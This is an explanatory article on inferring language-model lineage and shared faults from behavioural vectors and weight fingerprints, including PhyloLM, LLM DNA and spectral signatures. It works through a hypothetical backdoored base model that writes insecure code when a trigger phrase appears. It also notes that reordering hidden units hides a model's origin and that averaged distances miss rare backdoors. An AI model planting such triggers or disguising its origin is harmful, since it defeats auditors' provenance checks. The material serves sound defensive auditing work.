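# Grouping fine-tuned language models by similarity to find shared origins and shared failures

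## Fine-tuned models, their lineage, and why they are grouped

Grouping language models by similarity lets investigators learn about a large collection of models without examining each one in full. They take the same measurements of every model, either from its answers to a fixed set of prompts or from its internal layers, and record them as a vector, or list of numbers. Models with similar vectors go into one group. Investigators then use the groups to infer which models descend from a common original, to look for faults that the members share, and to justify testing a few members instead of all of them. They group models this way because most language models in circulation are modified copies of other models, and the records of who modified what are poor.

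### How one model becomes many

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining trains a model from scratch on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Pretraining is expensive; *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) cites a report that Meta used two clusters of 24,000 graphics processors to train Llama 3. A pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different base models, even when one company releases both under the same name.

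Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a few thousand worked mathematics problems. It starts from the pretrained weights and often changes them only slightly. Because fine-tuning costs orders of magnitude less than pretraining, most people who want a specialised model start from one that someone else has trained.

An adapter gets a similar result with even fewer computing resources. In the common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), training leaves the base model's weights fixed and produces only a small set of changes to add to them. If W is one weight matrix of the base model, the adapted model uses W + BA instead, where B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per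 cent as many. Developers can publish the adapter as a separate small file, which users must combine with the right base model for it to work.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) lists several more ways to get a child model from a parent. Quantization saves memory by storing the same weights at lower precision, for instance as 4-bit integers instead of 16-bit numbers. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, typically by averaging them, so a merged model has two or more parents. Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. The distilled child need not contain any of its parent's weights, so comparing weights may miss a relationship that comparing answers would reveal.

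The lineage of a model is the record of the steps that produced it. The lineages of many models form a family tree, with an arrow from each parent to each child, or a more complex graph without loops if some of the models are merges. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew such trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. One tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. The base model's children are five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes have children of their own. Some other chains on the site span nearly 40 generations.

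Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the roots of separate "families" because each is a base model, even though people would ordinarily call both "Qwen".

### How many models there are, and how many have a known parent

*On the Origin of LLMs* (Gao and Gao, 2023) reports 15,821 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2023. In October 2026, the site's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. The later figure also includes models for images, speech and other uses, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the growth is clear. A few base models account for a large part of it. Hugging Face's spring report on open models (2026) gave a figure of more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. By the site's summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, the count had reached 151,448 and was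 growing by about 180 to 210 a day.

Most of these models do not come with a usable record of their parent. For *TensorDex*, a paper on compressing stored models, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found lineage information for 25.8 per cent. It was missing for 54.3 per cent of the most-downloaded fifth and more than 88 per cent of little-used models. An earlier count in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) agrees fairly well, with a base-model tag on 29.6 per cent of 1,922,385 models. Only 7.1 per cent named their training datasets, so it is harder to find out what a model was trained on than which model it came from.

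Some models correctly leave the parent field blank because they are base models and have no parent. Lan and colleagues class 99.6 per cent of all models as fine-tuned, which would mean that very few of the blanks are correct, but that figure can't be checked directly because three quarters of the site's repositories name no parent. Entries in the field can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues note that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that misrepresent the true lineage. Derivative models also tend to have less written documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a child's model card (the page that describes a model) is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 per cent of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

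A model on Hugging Face usually comes with a configuration file, which the software needs to build the network before it loads the weights. Ajibode and colleagues reprint the file for a small chatbot called rockchatbot, which still contains the name "microsoft/DialoGPT-small", very probably its parent. Their method ignores such values and predicts missing fields using only the names of the settings and the repository's tags. A classifier guesses how a model was derived from a parent already on record, for example by fine-tuning or merging. Adding these guesses raised the number of chains in which every derivation step has a label from 31,795 to 131,788. The classifier does not identify unrecorded parents, so those have to be inferred from similarity between models.

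### An organisation with 200 models

Suppose an organisation runs 200 fine-tuned models. Its teams trained some, downloaded others, and rent a few from suppliers who offer them only as an online service. If its model register were as incomplete as the records for the most-downloaded fifth of models on Hugging Face, about 109 of the 200 would have no parent listed. The organisation then learns that a widely used base model has a backdoor. Somebody planted a phrase in the pretraining data, and the model writes insecure code whenever that phrase appears in a prompt.

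Nikolić and colleagues cite much the same situation as a motive for their work. When an audit finds a problem in a base model, the organisation has to identify which models in use derive from it, so that it can revoke, retrain or fortify them. Wrongly flagging a model leads developers to withdraw and retrain a sound one, while missing a descendant leaves a defective model in service.

It could try the phrase on all 200 models, and for a defect this well defined, it probably should. Grouping becomes attractive when the announcement is vague ("unsafe behaviour in some agentic settings"), when each test takes hours of expert time, or when the collection contains many thousands of models.

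### What an investigator can see

How to compare the models depends on what access the investigator has to them.

An investigator who can only send prompts and read replies, like any customer of an online service, can still count how often two models give the same answer or how often one model fails on a given prompt. The provenance test built by Nikolić and colleagues, which checks statistically whether one model derives from another, uses only the first token of each reply. If a service picks its tokens partly at random, the tester can repeat the prompt and take the most frequent first token.

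Token probabilities show differences between models that the text alone does not. For example, two models may both continue a sentence with "blue", one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.4. Each prompt also yields many numbers instead of a single token, so an investigator usually needs fewer prompts.

Access to the weights also gives access to the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes as it processes an input. The investigator can then describe a model layer by layer, compare its weights with those of a suspected parent, and read its configuration file, in addition to doing everything that narrower forms of access allow. Comparing weights can take a lot of computation, however. Lan and colleagues describe an earlier storage system, ZipLLM, that counts the differing bits between pairs of models when lineage metadata is missing. It has to read every byte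 of every candidate pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. A set of 200 models has 19,900 pairs, which is manageable, but the repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 form about 3.8 trillion, so it is appealing to reduce each model to a short vector before making comparisons.

The organisation's models also differ in the access they allow. If it wants to compare all 200 in the same way, it is limited to what the rented ones provide, which may be only text. Otherwise it has to split the collection and use different methods on the parts.

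### Three inferences in a chain

Suppose the organisation measures all 200 models and finds 40 whose vectors lie close to that of the defective base model. It tests a handful of the 40 for the backdoor and issues a verdict on the whole group. That verdict depends on three separate inferences:

- from similar vectors to common ancestry: the 40 models are close to the base model, so they descend from it;
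- from common ancestry, or directly from similar vectors, to a common fault: they descend from it or resemble it, so they have its backdoor;
- from one member to the rest: the models under test have the backdoor, or do not have it, so the same holds for the others.

Inferring ancestry from similarity can produce both false positives and false negatives. Models trained on similar data behave alike even when they share no ancestry, and heavy fine-tuning can make a model less similar to its parent. No fixed degree of similarity proves descent, so Nikolić and colleagues compare the suspected pair with control models known to be unrelated, to see how much agreement arises by coincidence.

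Knowing a model's ancestry for certain does not show whether it has the fault. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which may remove the backdoor, leave it intact, or add a defect that no relative has. A model outside the family may also have the fault, because its base model may have been trained on the same poisoned text.

Generalising from one member to the rest assumes that the members are alike in the respect that matters. This is more dangerous when the tested member is clean, because the organisation may clear all 40 and so certify a defective model that nobody has tested. Condemning all 40 because one has the backdoor leads, at worst, to some needless retraining. How many members the organisation would have to test to avoid certifying a defective model depends on how rare the fault is within the group.

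Showing that models share a parent and showing that they share failures require different evidence. Researchers test a method for finding parents on models whose parents they already know. Even an almost perfect result doesn't show whether models with the same parent fail on the same prompts, because the test doesn't measure failures.

### What a vector reflects

Two models can have similar vectors because they share a base model or fine-tuning data, or because they are about equally capable. Which of these matters most depends largely on what the investigator measures.

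Answers to exam questions mostly reflect ability. If two models each answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly, they must agree on at least 80 of them, regardless of who trained them or on what data. Comparing models by which questions they get right therefore tends to group models of similar ability. Answers to prompts from the same field as the fine-tuning data reflect that data instead. For example, two models with different bases, both fine-tuned on one company's support transcripts, will probably answer a customer's complaint in the same tone and layout. To reveal ancestry, the prompts should be ones where neither ability nor recent training determines the answer. Nikolić and colleagues therefore use short random sequences and avoid openings like "To be or not to", which nearly every model would complete with the same word.

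Measurements that don't use the model's behaviour have the same problem. Gao and Gao grouped models by the spelling of their names and found recognisable families, but they warn that the higher branches are not a true evolutionary tree. Laufer and colleagues compared metadata and found siblings more alike than parent and child, but this finding concerns how people label models rather than what the models do. Weights are a sounder basis, though the nearest model in weights need not be the parent. Lan and colleagues took five variants of one Qwen model and stored each as a set of differences from another model. Using the pretrained base model as the reference for all five saved 29 per cent of the space. Using the best-fitting reference for each saved 47 per cent, so at least some of the five had a closer match than their common ancestor.

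The organisation therefore needs at least two sets of measurements. Next-token choices on odd, unpredictable prompts are a reasonable way to find descendants of the defective base model, but they reveal little about the backdoor because a random prompt is very unlikely to contain its trigger phrase. To group the models by fault, the organisation would have to record how often each one writes insecure code on coding prompts with and without the phrase.

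## Describing a model by its outputs

A behavioural vector describes a model by its answers rather than by its layers. For exam questions, the vector holds a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Free text is harder to encode because two replies can mean the same thing in different words, and a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Published methods differ mainly in how much of each reply they keep. PhyloLM keeps the first four characters, while LLM DNA and the data kernel perspective space use a second model to turn the whole reply into numbers.

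### PhyloLM

*PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) borrows a formula from population genetics that compares two populations by how common each variant of a gene (an allele) is in each. It treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and the token that continues the prompt as an allele. Asking a model to continue one prompt many times corresponds to examining one gene in many individuals.

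Write P₁(a|g) for the probability that model 1 continues prompt g with token a. The Nei similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g) P₂(a|g) / √( Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)² )

where each sum runs over all prompts and all tokens. The distance is D = −log S, using the natural logarithm. S is 1 if the two models have identical probabilities and 0 if they never produce the same token.

Here are three invented models, with two prompts and two possible tokens for each prompt:

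| Model | Prompt 1, first token | Prompt 1, second token | Prompt 2, first token | Prompt 2, second token | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.40 |

For A and B the products are 0.56, 0.06, 0.30 and 0.20, which add up to 1.12. Dividing by √(1.20 × 1.08), or 1.138, gives a similarity of 0.984 and a distance of 0.016. For A and C the products add up to 0.72, so the similarity is 0.555 and the distance 0.588.

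B and C are 0.381 apart, so the route from A to C through B adds up to 0.397, which is shorter than the direct distance of 0.588. On a map, a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so an algorithm that treats Nei distances as map distances may give wrong results.

Customers of an online service often cannot see these probabilities, so Yax and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They took lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and a set of coding problems, and cut each line off at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters. Each model continued 128 of these fragments 32 times each, for a total of 4,096 short queries per model. This uses roughly a tenth of the tokens needed to run MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models. A fragment is useless for comparing models if they all complete it the same way or if no two of them ever agree.

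Taking too few samples makes models look less similar than they are. With one sample per prompt, a model's estimated probabilities for each prompt are a single 1 and the rest 0, so in the example its sum of squares is always 2. A and B would then have an expected similarity of 1.12 / 2 = 0.56, and A would score only 0.60 against a second sample from itself. With 32 samples per prompt, the expected similarity of A and B rises to about 0.96. Adding prompts does not correct this, though Yax and colleagues found that it makes the result more stable from one set of prompts to another.

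Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, the method grouped Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom models into clear clusters, and within Llama the clusters followed version and size. OPT, Pythia, Falcon and the early GPT-3 models were more mixed. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained from scratch, but their training text overlapped because each used its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

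Some fine-tuned models, however, were surprisingly far from their parents. Falcon-7B was closer to Falcon-40B, a separate base model, than to its own fine-tuned child, Falcon-7B-Instruct. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat hardly resembled any model in the collection, including its parent. Yax and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made this very small model forget much of what it had learned.

They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. They compressed each model's similarities to all the others into 15 numbers, fitted a regression on every family but one, and predicted the scores of the family left out. Across six benchmarks and two sets of prompts, the correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.68, which accounts for roughly half of the variation between models. The correlation ranged from 0.88 for MMLU to 0.43 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.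 Within families it still averaged 0.64, so the predictions did not rely only on some families being better than others.

Predicting scores from the distances is a useful way to estimate ability with little compute, but it suggests that the distances reflect ability as well as ancestry. A predicted score also doesn't show which questions a model will get wrong, so it can't identify shared faults.

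### LLM DNA

Four characters preserve very little of a reply that runs to several paragraphs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, use the whole reply, and they begin with a mathematical definition. They treat a model f as a function that takes any text up to some maximum length and returns a score for every possible output text. The distance between two models is

d(f₁, f₂) = √( Σ μ(x) ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖² )

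where μ(x) is the probability of meeting prompt x, and ‖ ‖ is the ordinary length of a vector. The "DNA" of a model is a much shorter vector τ that roughly preserves these distances. For two fixed positive constants c₁ and c₂, every pair of models must satisfy

c₁ d(f₁, f₂) ≤ ‖τ₁ − τ₂‖ ≤ c₂ d(f₁, f₂).

The right-hand inequality means that models that behave alike have similar DNA, a property Wu and colleagues call inheritance. The left-hand inequality gives the converse, that models with similar DNA behave alike, which they call genetic determinism.

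The proof that such vectors exist uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result in geometry. Any K points in a space of very many dimensions can be mapped into a much smaller space with all the distances between them nearly intact, and the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of K. A random linear map achieves this with probability at least 1 − 2/K², or about 99.998 per cent for 305 models. Halving the permitted distortion roughly quadruples the number of dimensions needed.

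The lemma holds for any finite set of points, whether they represent models or photographs, so the proof can't establish anything about descent. For the inheritance property, Wu and colleagues define an evolutionary step, such as fine-tuning, as a change that moves a model's behaviour by less than a set distance. Child and parent then have similar DNA only because the definition already makes them behave alike. If fine-tuning moves a model's behaviour by more than that distance, the theorem doesn't apply.

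Genetic determinism is weaker than its name suggests, because the distance d averages over prompts. Suppose two models' outputs differ by Δ on prompts that contain a backdoor phrase and are identical on all others. If one prompt in a million contains the phrase, the distance between the models is Δ × √(1/1,000,000), or Δ/1000. The theorem therefore allows the two models to have almost identical DNA even though only one has the backdoor.

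There is also a gap between the definition and the practical method, since nobody can compute a score for every possible output on every possible input. The procedure that Wu and colleagues actually use has four steps:

1. Give the model 600 prompts, 100 from each of six public benchmarks, and record its reply to each.
2. Turn each reply into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, a network that gives texts of similar meaning similar vectors.
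3. Join the 600 vectors end to end.
4. Multiply the result by a random matrix, the same one for every model, which leaves 128 numbers.

The paper proves that an average over sampled prompts approaches the average over all prompts. It does not prove that distances between embedded replies follow the distances in the definition, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. The choice of 128 numbers also rests on experiments, in which accuracy levelled off at about that length.

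The main experiment covered 305 models from 153 organisations. Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs that Hugging Face records as related, added 83 random pairs that they assumed to be unrelated, and trained a classifier on four fifths of them. On the remaining pairs, the classifier was right 92 to 93 per cent of the time, depending on the embedding model, compared with 74 per cent for a classifier using PhyloLM distances. Accuracy was 59 per cent when guessing that two models are related whenever they come from the same organisation.

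The test is small, with about 33 pairs in each of five random splits, and random pairs are mostly easy to classify because the two models tend to come from different families. A harder version used only models that share Qwen's tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). On this version, DNA scored 83 to 87 per cent and PhyloLM 76 per cent. Random guessing had a precision of 0.68, which implies that a classifier could have been right about 68 per cent of the time by always answering "related". DNA still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the headline figures.

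Wu and colleagues argue that many of the classifier's false alarms are real relationships missing from Hugging Face's records. The best examples come from their map of all 305 models. According to their model cards, Vicuna-7B-v1.1 and Orca-2-13B were fine-tuned from Llama, but the cards don't give the version. On the map, Vicuna appears among the Llama base models and Orca among the Llama chat models, which suggests a likely parent for each. The model list in *PhyloLM* independently names the original Llama-7B as Vicuna's parent.

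The published list of false alarms is less persuasive. Nine of its fifteen pairs match two of Alibaba's Qwen models, often from different generations, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A common maker and similar data would explain these matches even if neither model descends from the other. The pairing of Falcon-7B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B looks more like a mistake than a discovery, as do the pairings of one small Qwen3 derivative with a Llama model and with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

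Wu and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves the vector. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 mathematics problems. Ten problems moved the vector by 0.69, and 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Oddly, ten problems were enough to produce most of the shift. Random variation in the replies may explain this, since it would also separate two measurements of an unchanged model, but the paper doesn't report how large that separation is.

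### The data kernel perspective space

In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) also embed whole replies, but they derive each model's vector from its distances to the other models. They have each of n models answer each of m prompts r times, then average the r embedded replies for each model and prompt. Each model's averages form a table X with one row per prompt. The distance between two models is the square root of the sum of squared differences between their tables, divided by a scaling factor.

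Helm and colleagues divide each distance between models by m, the number of prompts. This is harmless while the number of prompts is fixed, but if the embeddings have bounded length, every distance shrinks towards zero as prompts are added. A later paper on the method divides by √m instead, which gives the root-mean-square difference per prompt.

The last step, multidimensional scaling, turns a table of distances between models into coordinates that reproduce those distances as closely as possible, much as one could redraw a map from the distances between cities. Each model's coordinates are its behavioural vector. Because the coordinates depend on the whole collection, adding a model means recomputing them all or placing the new model approximately. LLM DNA avoids this by computing each model's vector without reference to any other model.

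In one experiment, Helm and colleagues trained 50 adapters for the same base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 500 question-and-answer pairs each. Questions about politics and government stood in for sensitive data, and only half of the adapters were trained on any. Ten prompts on politics were enough to separate the two groups on the map, but it took about 50 prompts on unrelated topics to do as well. Because all 50 adapters share a base model, the separation reflects differences in their training data rather than in their ancestry.

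In a second experiment, Helm and colleagues measured the average toxicity of replies from 58 base, fine-tuned and merged models. They then tried to predict each model's toxicity from either its direct relatives in the family graph or its nearest neighbour on the map. Given enough prompts, the nearest neighbour gave better predictions. The test favoured the map, because the prompts used to draw it came from the same dataset as those used to score toxicity, so the vectors measured nearly the same behaviour they were meant to predict. Even so, the result suggests that an investigator who knows which fault to look for may do better with prompts aimed at that fault than with a correct family tree.

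#### How many queries it takes

A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so the map is only an estimate. Let γ be the variance of a model's embedded replies to one prompt, and let r be the number of replies collected per prompt. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues, 2024) shows that the estimate approaches the true map if γ, averaged over the prompts and divided by r, goes to zero for every model. The theorem guarantees convergence only along a subsequence, and the whole map may be rotated or shifted. If γ is bounded, it is enough for r to keep growing, however many prompts there are. A model that always gives the same reply to a prompt has γ = 0 and needs only one reply per prompt.

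That describes what happens in the limit, and an organisation with a budget needs an error for a finite number of queries. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models*, provide a bound. Under some assumptions about how replies are distributed, the error in the table from which the map is drawn is, with high probability, at most

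K n / √(m r) + Γ / r

where Γ is the ceiling on γ and K collects several other constants. The paper gives no general values for these constants, so the formula cannot tell an organisation with 200 models how many queries to send. It shows only how the requirement grows. If the collection doubles to 400, the number of prompts times the number of repeats must quadruple to keep the first term where it was. The paper's own commentary has repeats growing faster than n² and adds that the number of prompts "does not matter", which is hard to square with the m in the formula.

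Extra prompts cannot reduce the second term, because noise in the replies makes models look further apart than they are. On average, this noise adds (γ₁ + γ₂)/r to the squared distance between two models. Two identical copies of one model, each answering once per prompt, would appear about √(2γ) apart instead of 0. PhyloLM has the same problem when it takes too few samples. If all the models are about equally variable, the error does little harm because it adds the same amount to every squared distance, leaving their order unchanged. The error matters more when only some models give nearly fixed replies.

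In practice, Helm and colleagues ran each prompt once. Their experiments used between 10 prompts (for the adapters) and 2,000 (for the toxicity map). How well the prompts suit the question being studied seems to be a better guide to the right number than any theorem so far.

### What changes the vector besides the model

All of these methods can work from text alone, even though the Nei formula is written in terms of probabilities, so an organisation could apply them to the models it rents. If a service returns full token probabilities, PhyloLM doesn't need the 32 samples, which introduce error, at least when the models share a tokenizer. The two embedding methods don't benefit directly from probabilities. Each result describes a model as used in a particular way, and several things besides the weights affect it.

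The subject of the prompts seems to matter little for detecting related models. When Wu and colleagues replaced their 600 benchmark questions with strings of 100 random words, accuracy rose slightly, from 92 to 95 per cent. The choice of prompts still changes the measured distances between models. When they measured the same models on two unrelated pairs of benchmarks, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.78, so about two fifths of the variation in one set was unexplained by the other. Subject matters a good deal for detecting what a model was fine-tuned on. In the adapter experiment, political prompts were about five times as efficient as unrelated ones.

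A system prompt is a standing instruction that a service places before the user's text, often without showing it. Helm and colleagues made 550 "models" from a single copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat by giving each one a different sentence to precede every question. Half the sentences were about the statistician Ronald Fisher's scientific work and half were about his support for eugenics. With 100 questions about Fisher, the two groups separated clearly along the first coordinate of the map, although all the models had identical weights. Questions on other subjects would probably have shown a smaller effect.

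Chat services also wrap the user's text in markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which alone can hide a model's identity. Yax and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, run directly, did not appear close to the same model accessed through Mistral's chat service. The markers can lead a model to answer the text instead of continuing it. Given the fragment "# Math Help - 2-norm of a ma", the original Llama continued with "xtri", completing the word "matrix", whereas GPT-4 began a new sentence with "To f", as if answering a question. Yax and colleagues therefore analysed chat and completion models separately. Wu and colleagues gained one to three percentage points of accuracy by removing the chat format from models that normally use one, which is possible with downloaded models but usually not with rented ones.

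Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a low temperature favours the most likely token. Yax and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and did not study other values, but the invented model A illustrates the effect. Lowering A's temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes its probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06 on the first prompt, and from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31 on the second. The Nei distance between A at temperature 1 and A at 0.5 is 0.017, slightly more than the 0.016 between A and B. At temperature zero, A and C would never choose the same token, so the distance between them would be infinite.

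Models with different tokenizers may split the same word differently, so that one produces "Biden" as a single token and another produces "Bi" followed by "den". Comparing first tokens would count this as a disagreement, so PhyloLM compares the first four characters ("Bide") instead. This is a crude fix, because it also treats "computer" and "company" as a match. Embedding whole replies avoids the problem, but the result then depends on the embedding model. That dependence appears to be mild. Wu and colleagues computed distances with three embedding models, and the three sets of distances had correlations above 0.75 with one another. The smallest embedding model also worked about as well as the largest for detecting related models.

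The organisation with 200 models can estimate most of these effects by measuring one of its downloaded models twice with identical settings, then at another temperature, then with a typical system prompt. It cannot distinguish two models that are no further apart than two measurements of the same model. If changing the system prompt moves a model further than the usual gap between families, the organisation can't safely place its rented models on the same map as the rest.

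## Describing a model layer by layer

An investigator who can download a model can measure the network itself instead of its replies. A layer profile lists one or more measurements for every layer, in order of depth. Because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, a profile of the whole model mostly shows which base model the model came from. Subtracting the base model's values gives a difference vector, which mostly shows the effect of fine-tuning.

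Subtracting the base model's activations can greatly change how similar two fine-tunes appear. Suppose a base model has average activations of 100 and 40 on a fixed set of prompts, a medical fine-tune has 101 and 40, and a legal one has 100 and 41. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The two fine-tunes have a similarity above 0.9999, so they look almost identical. After subtracting the base, their vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their similarity is 0. The subtraction separates the medical model from the legal one but removes the evidence that they share a base.

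### The spread of the weights

One very simple whole-model profile comes from Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. Each layer of a language model contains an attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The mechanism has four weight matrices, known as query, key, value and output. The method has three steps:

1. Compute the standard deviation of the numbers in the query matrix of every layer, then do the same for the other three matrices. This gives four curves with one point per layer.
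2. Rescale each curve to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only its shape matters.
3. Correlate each curve with the matching curve of the other model, and average the four correlations.

Suppose the query matrices of a four-layer model have standard deviations of 0.020, 0.024, 0.030 and 0.026. A fine-tuned copy with values of 0.021, 0.024, 0.031 and 0.027 has a correlation of 0.99 with the original. But an unrelated model whose values rise steadily with depth, from 0.020 through 0.022 and 0.024 to 0.026, also has a correlation of 0.74 with it. Real models have dozens of layers, but if neighbouring layers have similar values, the values form smooth curves, which can easily correlate even when the models are unrelated.

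#### The Pangu dispute

Yoon and colleagues, who publish as the Honest AGI Community, applied the method to Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Huawei. In such a model, part of each layer consists of several alternative subnetworks, and each token passes through only some of them. They claim that Huawei made it by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, that is, by converting that ordinary model into a mixture of experts and training it further. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9.

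Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim in July 2025, stating that it had not built the model by further training of another manufacturer's.

There is little evidence that the method works on known cases. Yoon and colleagues checked four models with documented parents, including Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama-3.1-70B and a mixture of experts upcycled from Qwen-1.8B. All four kept curves close to their parents'. They also cite Pangu as proof that the fingerprint survives 13 trillion tokens of further training. This is circular, because the fingerprint is the evidence that Pangu had a parent.

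An outside test, reported in *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026), found a weakness in the fingerprint. Its scores for pairs of unrelated models overlapped substantially with its scores for pairs from one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, which differ mainly in size. The fingerprint did give high scores to models with a common base, so a high score would be expected if Huawei had started from Qwen, but the test did not settle whether Huawei had.

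Chen and colleagues propose a score called Trace, which separated the groups better than the older method. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix. If the weights average about zero, this is their standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which does not affect correlation. Trace and the older method must therefore give nearly the same curves for the attention matrices. The improvement probably comes from the feed-forward matrices, which make up the rest of each layer. Trace includes them, while Yoon and colleagues left them out of their main fingerprint because upcycling can alter them directly.

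The correlation of 0.927 shows that the curves of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B are much more alike than those of most pairs in the comparison. This would be explained if one model was derived from the other, but similar designs and training recipes might also explain it, and twelve models are too few to show how often they produce such similar curves. A correlation is also symmetrical, so it cannot show which model came first. The paper's further allegations, of plagiarism and a fabricated technical report, cannot be settled by measuring the weights because they depend on licences and on what Huawei's staff did.

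### Spectral signatures

A standard deviation records how large the weights are but nothing about their arrangement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, use the eigenvalues of WᵀW instead, where W is a weight matrix. These measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. In a well-trained network a few directions usually dominate, and one number, α, summarises how strongly:

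α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λ₀)

The sum runs over the k largest eigenvalues λᵢ, where k is half the number of eigenvalues, and λ₀ is the next largest. For a matrix with eigenvalues 8, 4, 2 and 1, k is 2, λ₀ is 2, and α = 1 + 2 / (ln 4 + ln 2) = 1.96. If the top two were 2.4 and 2.2 instead of 8 and 4, α would be about 8.2, so a low α means that a few directions dominate. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 leaves α unchanged because the formula uses only their ratios.

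Each layer has seven large matrices, so a 32-layer model has a signature of 224 numbers. To compare two models, Zhang, Liu and colleagues take one type of matrix at a time, compute the rank correlation between the two models' α values across the layers, and average the seven results.

The test used 128 models derived from eight base models, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (weights). Assigning each derived model to the base with the most similar signature gave the right answer for 126 of the 128 (98.44 per cent), where random guessing would get about 16. The errors mostly confused two versions of Mistral-7B. A model derived from any other base would still have been assigned to one of the eight, so the test doesn't show how well the signature can detect that a model comes from a base outside the set.

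The 128 models and their bases also formed tight clusters. The silhouette score is near 1 when models are much closer to their own cluster than to any other. It averaged 0.91 with the best clustering algorithm and 0.73 with three others. Signatures built from the size of the eigenvalues scored between 0.70 and 0.88. But the silhouette score measures only how compact the clusters are, and the researchers also used it to choose the number of clusters.

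Recognising strangers requires a cut-off, and the paper's own similarity scores show why one is hard to set. It also reports the plain cosine similarity of the models' weights, strung out into one long vector:

| Pair of models | Cosine of the weights | Spectral signature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its fine-tune Vicuna-1.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Llama-2-7B and its fine-tune Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
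| Llama-2-7B and the original Llama-7B, a separate base model | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B and a copy without 50 per cent of its weights | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B and a copy without 70 per cent of its weights | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| A merged model and each of its three parents | 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B and a copy with its hidden units in another order | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A cut-off low enough to recognise the merged model's parents would also classify Llama-2-7B as a relative of the original Llama-7B. The plain cosine separates these cases easily, but it fails completely in the last row. Reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer does not change the model's answers, so anyone can use it to hide a model's origin. The plain cosine might work better for an organisation whose suppliers have no reason to disguise anything, as long as the models have the same shape.

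The signature seems to form early. In one pretraining run that Zhang, Liu and colleagues followed, it fluctuated for the first 16,000 steps and then kept its shape. It is also hard to disturb afterwards. When they added random noise as large as the spread of the weights, the signature's similarity to the original was still 0.97. Noise on that scale would probably ruin the model's answers, so a profile that barely changes under it is well suited to tracing ancestry but not to finding faults.

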